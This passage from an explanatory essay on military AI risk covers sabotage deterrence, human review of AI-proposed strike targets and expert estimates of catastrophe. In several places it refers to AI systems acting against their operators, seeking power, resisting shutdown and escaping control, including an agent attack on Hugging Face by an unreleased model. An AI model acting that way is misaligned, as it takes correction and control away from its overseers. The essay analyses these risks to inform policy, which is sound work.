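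Rivals have two reasons to sabotage such a project. If it works, its owner might dominate them, and if its owner loses control of it, everybody might suffer. They could start by spying on the project and secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think powerful states are already in this position. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, so no state could easily protect its own.

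The most serious objection is that sabotage could itself start a war. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if leaders think carefully. Suppose a rival estimates a chance p that the project ends in disaster and a chance s that sabotage would prevent it. Sabotage also carries a chance w of starting a war that would be as bad as the disaster. On these terms, sabotage looks worthwhile if

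w < s × p

If p is 20% and s is 50%, leaders would accept any risk of war below 10%. A government that acted when the risk was 9% would be following the rule and would still start a war about one time in 11.

The estimates would also be poor, because AI research, unlike a missile launch, may speed up without any outward sign. A rival that waits for proof may be too late, so fear could push it to attack early, perhaps because of a false report. The data centre's owner might not recognise the attack as limited. If the data centre also helped to run air defences, bombing it would look like the first move of an invasion, and automated forces could respond before anyone had explained that the attack was limited.

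Past sabotage offers some support to both sides. Around 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The sabotage caused some delay without starting a war, but Iran replaced the machines and carried on. Israel and the United States still resorted to open attack in June 2025, when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The comparison with AI is limited, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, unlike the states most likely to lead in AI.

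To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear how they would respond at each stage, develop cyberattacks so that they don't have to use bombs, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that could calm suspicion. These precautions are sensible, but states that can agree on inspections and stages of response may also be able to agree on limits for the AI projects themselves, which would be safer than threatening to attack them.

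MAIM could also make control harder to regain. A state that fears sabotage has reason to bury its data centres, give them their own power and spread its models across several sites. These measures would also make a rogue AI system harder to switch off. And the threat of sabotage restrains only the race to build the most powerful systems, so it does not help the officer at the bridge with the software that is proposing targets today.

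### Does a veto mean much when review takes seconds?

Directive 3000.09, the nuclear promises and many treaty proposals all rely on a person who can say no. At 1,000 strikes an hour, ten reviewers splitting the work would each have 36 seconds per target, and people tend to trust a machine's advice even when they have more time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same congressional hearing as Chapa that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times.

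She is right if the person has to judge whether the target is correct. In 36 seconds an officer can read a recommendation and notice something absurd, such as a target in the wrong country, but can't compare old satellite images with new ones, a check that might have saved the school at Minab. An officer deciding whether to veto a strike also needs information that didn't come from the software. Petrov had some, but an officer who sees only the software's own summary can mostly check only whether that summary is consistent with the recommendation.

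A few seconds can be enough for human control if people have already made the important decisions. A ship's crew, for example, may set the area an automatic gun covers and the kinds of object it can hit, then switch it on to stop incoming missiles. The crew controls the gun mainly through those limits, so they don't need to judge every missile, as long as they can stop the gun and the limits keep it from hitting an airliner. The same approach would be much less convincing for a drone searching a town, because nobody can describe in advance every way a civilian might resemble a soldier.

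Armies could measure whether a human veto works. During exercises, trainers could secretly add 100 wrong targets to 1,900 correct ones. If reviewers rejected five of the wrong targets and 95 of the correct ones, they would have rejected 5% of each, which is no better than choosing at random. If they rejected 80 of the wrong targets and the same 95 correct ones, the veto would be stopping most mistakes while blocking few correct targets. Armies could repeat the test with less time per target to find the point at which reviewers stop noticing mistakes.

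Commanders could limit attacks to the rate at which people can check targets. Ten reviewers who need 20 minutes for each target can check 30 an hour, so the software would hold the 31st until a reviewer was free. An army that did this would strike fewer targets than an enemy with no such limit. It is doubtful that commanders would accept that during a war, but if they won't, they should stop describing the person who approves each strike as the safeguard.

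## How likely is a catastrophe, and why do experts disagree?

The likelihood of a catastrophe should partly determine whether an army slows its attacks so that officers can check every target. Individual experts put it anywhere from almost 0% to 100%, but they are often answering different questions. Nobody appears to have published a probability for losing control of advanced AI in an automated war.

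### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each of the six premises described earlier, assuming that the preceding premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that can plan become possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
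| Some misaligned ones seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he published only the new total. His doubts about the first two premises had roughly halved the original figure, so anyone who now considers those two premises certain and keeps his other numbers also gets about 10%.

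When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He admits that he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. His estimate covers only AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, so it leaves out a war that automated forces escalate while working as designed.

He doubted the fourth premise partly because he expected people to see many smaller failures, or warning shots, before a trillion-dollar one. He thought they might respond well enough to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably one of these warning shots.

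### What the surveys asked

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the same researcher has led four surveys of AI specialists, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but published only in September 2026.

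Two other groups asked about less extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons.

| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Result |
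|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 272 Delphi experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk |
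| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event, by 2050 | Median 62% |

These results are easy to misread because "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, whereas a loss of $100 billion is less than the roughly $160 billion that Carlsmith gives for Hurricane Katrina. The missile strike in Minab killed 175 people, so it would have met the panel's lowest threshold if AI had caused it.

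The AI Impacts survey has serious weaknesses. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. If the researchers who didn't reply would have given an average estimate of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%. The organisers also think researchers at frontier AI companies are underrepresented, which could bias the result in either direction.

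*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. It put a similar question to people attending an event at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way the survey frames its question about extinction. In the same survey, researchers thought it as likely as not that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. The organisers can't fully explain the gap.

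The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that the middle half of the answers in December 2024 ranged from 1% to 25%. Researchers gave those answers long before the incidents of summer 2026.

More recently, Anthropic's head of alignment research, Evan Hubinger, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He seems more worried about the near future than most of the people surveyed, but "meaningful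 risk" can't be converted into a probability.

### Forecasts about military AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what was most likely to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. This ranking doesn't give a probability for military systems.

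*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (IDM, 2026) reports that 26.8% of experts in the Delphi study named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, more than named any other risk. The experts still gave this category more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after allowing for cost-effective precautions. But the category combines hacking with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it provides no separate figure for automated forces.

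Studies that focus on military AI avoid giving numerical probabilities. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for charitable donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power war, nuclear war and the dangers of advanced AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) considers military hacking agents a credible path to catastrophe, but defines catastrophic risks as events of "low or unknown probability". Kempkey and colleagues, who come closest to addressing the combined risk from loss of control and automated warfare, declined to estimate it.

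### Four factors

Without an estimate, it can still help to see how military use might change the risk. Take a ten-year period and split the risk into four factors:

risk = chance that people deploy a dangerous system × chance that it acts against them × chance that they fail to stop it × chance that the result is catastrophic

All the numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Civilian use | Military use | Why military use might raise it |
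|---|---|---|---|
| People deploy a dangerous system | 0.2 | 0.3 | Leaders are in a hurry |
| It acts against its operators | 0.1 | 0.15 | Training rewards it for overcoming resistance |
| People fail to stop it | 0.2 | 0.4 | Its weapons keep working without contact |
| The result is catastrophic | 0.1 | 0.3 | It controls armed forces |
| **All four** | **0.0004** | **0.0054** | |

Each factor at most triples, but the risk rises 13.5-fold, from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 185. Someone could therefore believe military use makes a catastrophe much more likely and still expect it not to happen.

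People could reasonably choose very different numbers. Anyone who expects armies to reject unreliable weapons would lower the first factor, and critics of the instrumental-goal argument would lower the second.

### Why such products are unreliable

Multiplying the four factors gives a correct result only if each is estimated given the ones before it. People often estimate them separately, even though the same causes can affect all four. An army in a hurry, for example, may deploy a worse system, train it less carefully, monitor it less closely and connect it to more weapons.

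Suppose there is an even chance that the army is careful or reckless.

| Factor | Careful army | Reckless army | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys a dangerous system | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| System acts against it | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fails to stop the system | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Result is catastrophic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **All four** | **0.00005** | **0.04375** | |

The averages are the military figures from the previous table, which multiply to a risk of 0.0054. But the true risk is the average of the two armies' products, about 0.022, which is four times higher. Almost all of it comes from the reckless army, and multiplying the averages hides this.

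Dependence can also lower the risk. The systems most likely to misbehave might be clumsy ones that people catch easily. If the chance of failing to stop such a system were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the military figure would fall from 0.0054 to 0.00135.

Carlsmith warns about this problem in his own calculation. People may struggle to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. The number of steps can also distort the answer, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he was already used to the longer version.

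The four factors also leave out two of the dangers described earlier. People could gradually hand decisions to obedient software, or automated forces could escalate a war while following their rules. In both cases no system acts against its operators, so the second factor is zero and the product is zero too, however bad the result.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which they still class as "normal". They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent (extract in Stephens's blog post, also titled "AI as Normal Technology").

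Their argument relies partly on how slowly technology spreads. In slides about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, using it in products, and the spread of those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. The US military's slow planning of air missions is consistent with this argument. If armies adopt AI slowly, they have more time to find its faults.

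But a system can cause trouble before any customer adopts it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. Governments can also push for faster adoption, as Hegseth has.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence that the essay's argument is wrong.

### Can current methods produce such a system?

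Other sceptics doubt that today's methods will lead to AI capable enough to escape human control. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports that 52.4% of them thought AI with broadly human-level abilities needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 22.3% thought such AI already existed.

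Almost 64% of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Some of them must also have thought that a breakthrough was needed, so the poll, though small, suggests that people who doubt current methods don't always feel safe.

A breakthrough could come sooner if AI helps researchers find it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which is probably too high, according to the paper. In an April 2026 comparison of research decisions, the model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own measurements, and better research decisions don't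 guarantee a breakthrough.

In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* claimed that none of the developments needed for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence had appeared. That claim looks too strong after the attack on Hugging Face, even though people could still stop the agents involved. A system also doesn't need to be superintelligent to cause a bounded loss of control, particularly if an army has given it weapons.

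Some doubt also concerns the arguments themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who discuss sudden loss of control have put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models. Without these, it is hard to find the step where two people disagree.

### AI weapons already kill people

Another objection is that worrying about future catastrophes distracts from harm that AI is doing now. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens by making this point about war. The magazine cites a drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia and Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

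Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, isn't convinced that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia case was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the gas station and the kind of object to hit. Similar weapons have long existed. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies around until an air-defence radar comes on, then crashes into it. Sparrow did see something new in the Russians' use of a widely available chip and in the drone's reported killing of civilians. He expects machines to make more and more targeting decisions unless people act together to stop it.

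Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes a broader version of the objection. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes her telling a conference in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

These harms are a good reason to act now, but they don't make a later catastrophe less likely, and people can worry about both. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone could think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something happening today.

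The harm AI does now may also be an early stage of losing control of it later. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on AI risk, says people are handing AI more and more power, including decisions about whom to kill in war. If he is right, giving officers enough time to check targets could save civilians now and make it easier to keep control of AI later.

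The two concerns sometimes compete for money and diplomats' time. Founders Pledge advises donors to fund research on strategic risks and steps to build confidence between rival states, instead of a binding ban on autonomous weapons. Sparrow would presumably choose the ban. Both could be right about the facts and differ only in what they want to prevent first.

### Disagreements about facts and about what to do

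Much of the factual disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

Forecasters on the same panel also disagreed about whether early disasters would lead governments to impose protections before one killed a tenth of humanity. Experts also dispute whether developers can align powerful systems, whether military use makes failures more frequent, and how well people can stop a misbehaving system. Better tests and access to military records could narrow some of these disagreements, but researchers can't test a full catastrophe directly.

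How to act is a separate question that depends partly on how much risk people should accept and who bears the burden of proof. *Humanity in the Age of AI* recommends assigning a low probability to near-term catastrophe until concrete, repeatable evidence appears. But waiting for such evidence is dangerous if the first clear example is irreversible. IDM reports that many risk frameworks would classify a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require precautions.

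People who share the same worries can still want different policies. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said faster AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said slower development would.

Probabilities matter most when precautions are expensive. One of Hanania's readers argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. Suppose, very crudely, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a precaution would halve its probability. Counting only expected losses, the precaution is worth up to $1 trillion if the probability is 2% and $8.5 trillion if it is 17%. Either probability would justify spending $500 billion, but only 17% would justify $5 trillion. At the civilian example's 0.04%, the limit would be $20 billion, which could still pay for many exercises with the AI switched off.

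Another reader points out that some low forecasts may already assume that governments will restrict AI. A government that did nothing because of such a forecast would remove one of the reasons the forecast was low.
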